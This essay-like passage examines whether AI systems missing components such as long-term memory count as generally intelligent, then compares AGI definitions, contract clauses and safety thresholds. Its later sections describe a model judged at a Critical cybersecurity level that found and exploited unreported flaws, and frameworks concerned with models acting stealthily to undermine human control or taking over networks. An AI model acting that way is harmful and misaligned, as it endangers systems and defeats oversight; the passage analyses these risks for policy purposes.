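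In 2010, Adam Zeman and colleagues reported on M.X., a man who suddenly lost the ability to picture things in his mind. He still scored normally on standard tests of imagery and visual memory, and brain scans suggested that he was using another strategy. Because a component is a capacity to do something, M.X. may not have lost one. He lost the usual mechanism but compensated, which means he used a different mechanism to do what the missing one would have done. The biologist Craig Venter, who led one of the two teams that first sequenced the human genome, has said that he has no mental pictures either.

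Each of these patients had one severe gap, and they often used their remaining abilities to get around it. A person with amnesia can read a note, and a person with aphasia can remember what worked last time, but someone with both conditions could do neither. A system may likewise be able to lose any one component but not two together. GPT-5's profile resembles several patients combined, because it scored zero for storing memories and for avoiding made-up facts, and less than half marks for working memory and vision.

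### The argument that nobody has every ability

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are generally intelligent. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their starting definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, its central argument is that we call people generally intelligent even though no person knows everything or can do every cognitive task. A machine therefore doesn't need every ability either, and it doesn't need to work the way a human does.

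Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They say leading models have reached the first two.

The argument defeats the demand for a complete set. It doesn't show that any particular gap is harmless, because "everyone lacks something" is compatible with "there is something that everyone needs". No house has every feature found in houses, but every house needs something to hold it up. Chen and colleagues therefore have to defend each gap separately, and they do so briefly:

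| Missing capacity | Their answer |
|---|---|
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Goals of its own | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one |
| Avoiding false statements | People also have false memories and state them with confidence |

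The chess answer works if general intelligence means having skills, but if it means acquiring them, the master who took ten years to learn chess is at a serious disadvantage in a new game. The answer about oracles has a similar weakness. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations, and that anyone who points to an oracle is assuming otherwise without argument.

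Daniel Story noticed a tension in the definition. It measures machines against human tasks, many of which involve moving about, but the article calls the demand for a body a bias in favour of humans. The definition allows exceptions by saying "almost all", but it doesn't specify which tasks a system may fail or how to count them. Remembering yesterday, for example, could count as one task in a thousand or as part of every job that lasts longer than a day.

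Tim Maudlin, another commenter, attacked the comparison with how we judge people. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look harder on learning that manufacturers had filled some of the shelves with imitations. Similarly, we know a great deal about humans before we hear one speak. After an hour's good conversation with a stranger, we can assume that she will remember it tomorrow, because nearly everyone does. We can't assume this about a language model after the same conversation. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, but people who have the components we observe usually have the others too.

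*Nature* also published replies, including *AI and the human mind*, in which Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models produce text is enough to explain their behaviour, so nobody needs to suppose that they understand anything. But explaining how a system works doesn't rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists explained all of a person's behaviour by the activity of nerve cells, the person would be no less intelligent. The known mechanism is also only part of an explanation. Leon Bergen, one of the article's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

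A second reply is that success on tests can hide missing capacities. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's letter to *Nature*, describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even if the material included warnings of uncertainty. The experiment is useful evidence because it identifies a specific capacity, adjusting confidence to evidence, that comparing the final ratings alone would miss.

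Their economic evidence is less useful. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years and reports that few firms have earned much from it. Low returns can result from high costs, slow reorganisation or legal caution. H.M. had an above-average IQ but would have been little use to most employers, so economic value is a poor measure of how intelligent someone is.

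*Turing cycles* (2026) objects mainly to the question of whether an incomplete set is enough. It treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. On this view, it is more useful to ask what a missing component prevents a machine from doing.

### The weakest part

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind's overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which the weakest components limit however good the others are. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do.

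Some parts of an engine matter more than others. A car doesn't start without a fuel pump, but it runs with a broken alternator until the battery is flat, and it runs without a turbocharger, though with less power. The comparison supports the general claim only if every component of a mind is like the fuel pump. H.M. was more like the car with the broken alternator, since he could do most things for a few minutes at a time.

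Hendrycks and colleagues also add up their ten scores, which treats the components quite differently. In a sum, ten extra points for mathematics make up exactly for ten lost points for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a family of averages that ranges from full compensation to none:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The component scores are s₁ to s₁₀, each as a percentage of its own maximum, and p controls how much a high score can offset a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values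 of p from −1 to 1.

Hendrycks and colleagues list GPT-5's ten scores as 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The scores add up to 570, so their ordinary average is 57%. The zero for memory storage makes their product, and therefore their geometric mean, 0. The table shows what happens if only the storage score changes.

| Storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
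|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 38.6% | 8.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 58.0% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 10% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 49.1% | 30% |
| 100% | 67.0% | 61.1% | 55.4% | 30% |

Raising the storage score from 0% to 1% adds 0.1 points to the ordinary average and 38.6 points to the geometric mean. Raising it from 1% to 100% adds only another 22.5 points to the geometric mean. Yet a system that remembered one conversation in a hundred would be hardly more useful than one that remembered none.

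Fourati avoids this collapse by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. The published geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16% rather than 0, and a smaller replacement would have lowered it. (Fourati also gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, while Hendrycks and colleagues give 57%.) The final measure is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

### What the choice of average assumes

Suppose each score is the chance that a component does its part of a job correctly. If each job needs only one component, and the jobs are spread evenly over the ten, GPT-5 would succeed at 57% of them, the ordinary average of its scores. If every job needs all ten components and their errors are independent, its success rate would be the product of the ten scores, which is 0. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product.

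So anyone who picks a value of p has already decided how far one component can make up for another. With the ordinary average, a gap in one component lowers the total by at most a tenth, while with the geometric mean, one complete gap reduces it to zero. Neither calculation is evidence about which assumption is true of minds.

Fourati's evidence is that extreme imbalance between a person's abilities tends to go with impairment, and that working memory and speed limit how well people reason. This suggests that components depend on one another, but not that a zero on any one of them rules out general intelligence. Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind as an infant, held Newton's former chair of mathematics at Cambridge. He would have scored zero for visual processing, which would have made his geometric mean zero. H.M.'s overall score would depend on whether a grader gave him a point for the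 floor plan.

The geometric mean also depends on how finely a list divides the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues score GPT-5 separately on storing memories (0%) and retrieving them (40%), whereas Burnell and colleagues treat both as one faculty. If the two were merged into one component and scored at their average, 20%, the geometric mean of GPT-5's nine scores would be 54% instead of 0%. The ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 61%. Dividing components further lowers the score. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the components, GPT-5's score for hearing falls from 60% to almost nothing, partly because it scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. By this standard, a completely tone-deaf person would score zero for hearing.

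Fourati argues that the stricter measure matches performance on hard tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% on the stricter measure than to its 58% on the other. GPT-4 scored 6% on another difficult test, close to its 7% on the stricter measure. But these are only two matches, each on a different test, and a percentage on one test doesn't mean the same as a percentage on another. Harder puzzles would have lowered both models' scores without changing how balanced either model is.

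Fourati also applied the measure to 17 AI benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. One benchmark is exceptionally hard contest mathematics, and GPT-5.1 solved 1% of it. Most people would solve none of it, so the geometric mean would give them an overall score of zero. A low score on a hard benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a component is missing. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the whole range of averages.

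A more accurate formula would average the scores of the components that the tasks don't require, then multiply the result by the score of each component they do require. Writing this formula requires knowing which components are essential, and long-term storage is the leading candidate.

### Substitutes for stored memories

The argument about the two lights proved that a system needs some record of the past to report on it reliably, and that the record can be outside the system. In current AI systems the record is usually text. Each of the four main ways of keeping it has its own weakness:

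| Method | What it keeps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Everything so far, word for word | It fills up, and costs rise with length |
| Notes written by the model | Whatever the model chose to record | It loses details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Search over old records | Almost any amount of text | It finds only what the search happens to match |
| Further training | Skills and habits as well as facts | It can overwrite what the model already knew |

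Suppose a model can take in a million tokens at once and reads or writes 200,000 per working day. Its context is full after five days. A project of sixty working days involves twelve million tokens, so the harness has to discard or condense eleven-twelfths of them. Long contexts also require a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

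Searching avoids the limit on size, but the system has to know what to look for. For example, a client might tell an assistant in March that a red and green slide gave her a headache, then ask for a poster in June. A person would probably remember the slide without trying, but a search for "poster" might not find it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that search tools were designed to look up facts in a database, and that the tools' success can hide a system's lack of any memory that grows with experience.

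People with amnesia use the same kind of substitute, sometimes very successfully. The psychologist Barbara Wilson and colleagues described J.C., a law student who became severely amnesic after a brain haemorrhage. Over several years he built a system of notes, alarms and fixed routines, and he eventually lived alone and supported himself by repairing chairs. Written records can therefore compensate for a great deal, but J.C. could still acquire habits, which he needed to maintain the system and learn his trade.

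The amnesic patient H.M. could learn a skill, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, without remembering the lesson. A language model with a notes file has the opposite pattern. It can keep a description of the lesson, but practice doesn't change its weights. Written instructions can substitute for some skills, such as filing a report, but they work poorly for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as noticing that something looks wrong on an X-ray.

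On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort reached nearly two-thirds of the score when it relied on its own notes that it reached with its reasoning preserved, but the notes evidently left out things it later needed. The games are also short compared with a job, so the results provide little evidence about learning over months.

In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after initial training, as an unsolved problem. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports this alongside his more recent forecast that AGI could arrive within two to three years. Hassabis also counted memory among the unsolved problems, since assistants can lose track of important information even with very large contexts. His view matters because he runs a leading laboratory, though it is an opinion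 and not a measurement. He evidently expects researchers to close these gaps soon.

The obvious way to close this gap is to keep training the model as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained to take in new experiences. A 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights contains 16 million numbers. The adapter leaves them fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together contain only 64,000 numbers. Training those takes far fewer computing resources. But a network uses the same weights for many purposes, so learning something new can damage something it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

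One influential theory holds that brains avoid this problem with two systems. The hippocampus records an experience at once, and the rest of the cortex absorbs it slowly, mixed with older material, so that it disrupts older memories less. On this account, a language model has a fast store in its context and a slow store in its weights, but in ordinary use nothing moves information from the context to the weights.

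### Amnesia, discovery and continuity

Some writers think this gap explains why language models don't come up with more new ideas. The Algorithmic Bridge's *They die every day* quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who calls the models "truly amnesiac". Branwen also argues that nobody with this kind of amnesia is known to have produced a major novelty. But severe amnesia and major novelties are both rare. Suppose that a thousand people have had the condition for most of their adult lives and that one person in 10,000 produces a major novelty. Even if amnesia made no difference, there would be a 90% chance that none of the thousand had produced one.

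A better argument is that a years-long discovery depends on remembering which ideas failed, so J.C.'s methods would have to keep a record of those failures as well as his appointments.

Others care more about whether the system stays the same over time. Natangelo (2025) proposes a Narrative Continuity Test because language models keep no lasting state and rebuild the context for every response. To pass, a system would need memory for its situation, lasting goals, the ability to correct itself, a stable style and a consistent role. Most of these have little to do with whether it can solve a problem today. Lasting goals are the exception, because nobody can finish a year-long project after forgetting its purpose. A notes file can record a goal, as J.C.'s notes did, so a system could meet this requirement without changing its weights.

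### Whether the notebook counts

If a system can use notes in place of memory, it may seem arbitrary to say that it lacks memory. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as Inga did, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as her memory does in hers.

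"The Extended Mind" counts a written record as part of someone's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking them, and perhaps also because he accepted each entry when he wrote it. The notes that a harness shows a model at the start of every session come close to meeting these conditions. An archive does not meet them if the model consults it only when it happens to search.

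The best-known objection, from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that relying on something doesn't make it part of one's mind. A sailor may be unable to navigate without a chart, but the sailor still does the navigating. For AI, the objection counts against saying that the model itself has long-term memory. It counts much less against saying that the model and its harness together can store new information, since that is a claim about what the whole system does. Whether the memory is attributed to the model or to the whole system doesn't change which jobs the system can finish.

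Robert Rupert's objection is more relevant here because it concerns what the two kinds of memory do. Human memories affect one another. Someone who knows an old phone number well may take longer to learn the new one, but both are equally easy to write in a notebook, so the notebook is better in that case. The same interaction, however, lets a doctor's thousandth patient change how she sees the next one even if she has forgotten the thousandth, whereas entries in a file have no effect until something reads them.

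### Enough for what?

An incomplete set is clearly enough for many tasks. H.M. could take an intelligence test, and Varley's patients could do arithmetic. A language model that stores nothing can prove a theorem or write a program if everything it needs fits into its context. These tasks either end before the missing component matters or can be done with something else in its place.

In open-ended learning, each thing learned has to help with the next. This requires some way of storing the past, by the same argument as with the two lights. Vargha-Khadem's patients learned at school without remembering particular events, which suggests that this kind of memory is not necessary. It is still uncertain whether notes alone are enough. One test would be to give two agents the same unfamiliar job for a year, one with notes and fixed weights, the other with weights that change as it works. If the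 agent with notes kept improving as quickly as the other, on tasks that nobody could have written instructions for, changing the weights would not be necessary.

Whether a system with an incomplete set of components can count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. A system with no long-term storage could qualify under Chen and colleagues' definition, but it could not reach the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Experiments can't decide between these definitions, but each should apply to people and machines in the same way. H.M. learned normally for 27 years, until 1953, and then almost stopped. A language model learns during training, but if its weights then stay fixed, it retains new information only when someone records it for the model. If this limitation alone means that the model isn't generally intelligent, then H.M. wasn't either after 1953. Anyone who judges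 the two differently has to point to something else that H.M. had and the model lacks.

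## Incomplete systems and the thresholds in definitions, contracts and safety rules

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a label such as "generally intelligent", a contract term or a safety duty. A missing cognitive component can keep a system below one threshold but have no effect on whether it reaches another. This is because some thresholds measure how many tasks a system can do, while others measure the money it could earn or the damage it could cause.

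### How definitions of AGI treat gaps

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. An Emerging AGI does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The thresholds for the three higher levels are the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile and performance beyond any human.

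A Competent AGI has to meet its standard on only most cognitive tasks, so it can fail some outright. But the ability to learn new skills is a prerequisite for generality in this framework, so a gap in learning matters more than most others. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme is stricter, because a system that scores zero on one of the ten components cannot exceed 90%, and only a system with the complete set can score 100%.

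OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition names no cognitive components, and whether a system that lacks one can meet it depends on how the work is counted. Suppose every job consists of twenty equally valuable tasks, and a system outperforms people at nineteen of them but cannot do the last, which requires remembering what happened a month ago. The system outperforms people at 95% of the tasks but cannot do any whole job, so it reaches the threshold of "most" work only if work is counted by task.

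Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, has another objection to the charter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A rise in nurses' pay could therefore move an unchanged system below the threshold.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Levels of AGI, the component list and Chollet's definition by learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones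 chose the definitions, scored them and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so other scorers or newer systems could lead to different results. But the exercise shows how people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

### When money or law depends on the word

For several years, OpenAI's commercial relationship with Microsoft depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the public wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and named Microsoft as its preferred partner. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its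 systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The result of this test depends on revenue and running costs, so a system that stored no new memories could pass and a machine with every human ability could fail.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, so both companies had a financial interest in how the panel treated a model's missing abilities. Microsoft would have had a reason to emphasise them, and OpenAI a reason to call them unimportant.

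That incentive lasted only six months. Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that readers can't tell from the public documents why the terms changed or whether the panel still has a function. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which relays reporting by Axios.

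The European Union's AI Act applies to much less capable systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Act's introductory text, a model counts as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next token. Many models that nobody would call an AGI fit this description.

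The Act imposes further duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can check this number without agreeing on what intelligence is, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these models and those that a Californian law calls frontier models. A developer can therefore have legal duties for a model with serious gaps in its abilities, whether or not anyone considers it an AGI.

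### What safety frameworks measure

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to tools |
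| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

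A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development too.

These thresholds name tasks and effects, not components, but meeting some of them still requires a broad set of components. A model that attacks computer systems without human help has to plan and track its progress, whereas one that helps a novice can leave much of this to the novice. The framework comes closest to naming a component in its list of capabilities for further research, which includes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

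Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used similar thresholds in 2025. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, which would require more components than giving technical advice.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) said its September update sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures, and that it applies some protections before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The 2025 framework also covered a model's ability to understand its own situation and act stealthily, which is closer to a component. These abilities were included because they could be dangerous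 in themselves, since a model that has them might undermine human control.

The thresholds would give different results for a model that does any single day's work as well as an expert but remembers nothing from the day before.

| Threshold | Would the model cross it? |
|---|---|
| Competent AGI | Depends on how many tasks last longer than a day, and on whether learning that vanishes overnight is enough |
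| 100% on the component list | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs |
| The reported $100 billion test | Yes, if customers pay enough |
| General-purpose model under the AI Act | Yes |
| High, biology and chemistry | Yes, if its advice is good enough, because the user can keep notes |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Yes, if it can finish an attack within a day or a harness keeps its notes |

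### Two judgements about one model in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

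AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, that there is no generally accepted test, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems can do. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but it attributed the proof to a more capable internal model and used Astra only to formalise and verify it. If a company's models each lack something different, it doesn't have a single system with a complete set unless it connects them so that they can fill each other's gaps.

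Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, responded to Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They would accept success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A system could fail two tasks and still pass, but it would have to succeed at one or more of the three hardest, which are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries. Almost everyone would fail this test, so failing it does not show that a system lacks the kind of general intelligence ordinary people have.

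Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If he is right, Astra's set of components is incomplete. But H.M. could not remember breakfast, which an eight-year-old can do, so Walsh's prediction counts against Brockman only if AGI requires a complete set. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored very well, tests only part of human intelligence, and he doubts that any single test could cover a general ability.

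Other researchers disagreed about which gaps matter. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks, and that models can now call on other programs where they are weak. He treats a gap as harmless if something outside the model can fill it. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows. For Bach, inefficient learning is a serious gap however many tasks a model can do. Agüera y Arcas judges general intelligence by breadth and Bach by learning efficiency, so they could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

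Evidence about real work would be the most relevant to OpenAI's charter. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra at launch on GDPval, its test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The newsletter accepts that the omission doesn't disprove Brockman's claim and that a high score wouldn't have proved it. GDPval's tasks are single assignments, so they would not reveal problems that appear only over months of work.

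In a separate judgement about Astra's danger, OpenAI said on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, two days before the briefing, OpenAI placed Astra at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first model to receive that designation.

Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the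 browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These are OpenAI's own findings, although maintainers of the affected software can check the flaws OpenAI reports to them. The findings are strong evidence of dangerous ability in one area, whether or not Astra can do everything an eight-year-old can. Astra also reached the threshold despite its difficulty in keeping useful notes on ARC-AGI-3.

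By September, neither the licence nor the payments between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on a declaration of AGI, but the Critical designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and initially limited access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI still controls its safety thresholds much as it once controlled the declaration of AGI. It writes them, decides whether a model has crossed them and can revise them. Its safety advisory group makes recommendations, its leaders decide and a committee of its board oversees them. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Outsiders can check a threshold that names a task more easily than one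 that depends on the meaning of AGI, but the company still has an interest in the result.

### Why safeguards should not wait for a complete set

A system can lack some components of general intelligence and still have all the ones that a harmful task requires. A safety rule that applies only when a system has every component on a list could therefore take effect after the system has become able to cause harm.

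Suppose a list has ten components, a harmful task requires three of them, and machines acquire the ten one at a time, with every order equally likely. There is a 30% chance that the last component acquired is one of the three. In the other 70% of cases, the task becomes possible before the list is complete. If the task requires eight components, this happens in 20% of cases. The real order is not random, but in any order, safeguards that wait for a complete list cannot take effect before the task becomes possible, and may take effect after it.

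The argument is even stronger when a person uses a system to cause harm, because the person supplies some of the components. Someone who wants to make a weapon already has a goal, a memory and the ability to do physical work. If they lack only expert knowledge, a model that provides it supplies the missing component, even if the model has no long-term memory and cannot act on its own. This is why the High threshold in biology and chemistry measures how much a model helps a novice.

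Completeness is the wrong trigger for strict safeguards, but it doesn't follow that every system with a dangerous component needs them. A library catalogue can help someone find a book on poisons, yet it supplies only a small part of what a poisoner needs. A good trigger has to separate systems that make a harm much more likely from those that barely affect it.

One way to find such a trigger is to identify the components a harm requires and test for each. This is difficult because different sets of components may be enough for the same task. The search program that beat language models at the ARC-AGI-3 preview games showed that a system may not need the components evaluators have in mind. Testing whether a system can do the harmful task avoids this problem.

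Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators test parts of the task instead. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons check whether a model can provide sensitive information about five stages: thinking of a threat, acquiring materials, producing more of the agent, formulating it and releasing it. They also check whether the model can use tools for related tasks, such as ordering materials online. A model could pass every stage and still be unable to guide a novice through the whole process, or it could fail a stage that the novice could manage without help. These tests therefore provide less certain evidence than Astra's demonstration of a complete attack.

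### Limited autonomy, early triggers and the harness

Critics of early safeguards can reply that missing abilities make systems much less dangerous in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to have trouble with long, many-step tasks. An AI agent trying to take over a company's network might need to work for weeks without losing track of which machines it had entered. If it could not, it might do little damage without human help, even if it were skilled at writing attack programs.

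OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. Under its framework, a developer could defend a model's safety by showing that it cannot carry out tasks autonomously, including harmful ones. But the framework lists this only as protection against a misaligned model, one that causes harm the user didn't intend. It relies on measures such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access to protect against malicious users. A gap in autonomy offers much less protection against misuse, because a person can direct a model that couldn't complete the task alone.

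The other objection is that safeguards use computing resources and can delay or block useful work. OpenAI's monitoring after the summer's security problems had a computing overhead of about 20%, Constantin reported. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held some larger runs until 28 August. It also warned users that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If safeguards stop a hospital's security team from finding a flaw that criminals later exploit, they have contributed to the harm.

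A company may also fear that its rivals will release equally dangerous models without similar safeguards. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its own safeguards if it confirms that a rival has done so. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These objections are strongest when the gap is real and lasting. But an evaluator may mistake poor elicitation for a missing component, and someone may later fill a real gap with a harness. Writing a harness can take days rather than months because the model needs no further training. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a better harness can greatly improve a model's performance. For this reason, OpenAI tests its models with the best harnesses available and still treats the results as a lower bound on what users may achieve.

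Safeguards also take time to build. Twenty-five days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its statement that the safeguards were sufficient, and much of the work built on protections for earlier models. If someone could fill a gap in an incomplete system in one week, a developer who waited for that before starting on safeguards would be more than two weeks late. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

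But a harness can't fill every gap. It can store a plan, but it may not give a model the judgement to make a good one. The handcrafted harness that greatly helped Opus 4.6 on one ARC-AGI-3 game did not help it on another. If the possibility of a better harness were enough to justify the strictest safeguards, every model would need them. The weight given to a gap should therefore depend on how likely it is to be real and to last.

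### A decision with numbers

Suppose a harm would cost $200 billion and safeguards that fully prevent it cost $2 billion. If the harm has a 5% chance of happening without safeguards, its expected cost is 0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion, so the safeguards are worth buying. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is $1 billion, so they are not. The break-even probability is $2 billion / $200 billion, or 1%.

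The same calculation works for many similar models. If each has a 5% chance of causing the harm, one in twenty does, and protecting all twenty costs 200 to prevent a loss of 1,000. If the chance is 0.5%, one in two hundred does, and protecting all of them costs 2,000 to prevent the same loss.

Now suppose the chance would be 5% for a model with every component the harmful task needs, and that a gap lowers it to 0.5%. The developer is not certain that the gap is real and will last. If q is the probability that it is and does, the overall chance of harm is

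0.5% × q + 5% × (1 − q)

| Probability that the gap is real and lasts (q) | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Are safeguards worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50% | 5.0 | No |
| 95% | 0.73% | 7.3 | No |
| 90% | 0.95% | 9.5 | No |
| 80% | 1.40% | 14.0 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.75% | 27.5 | Yes |

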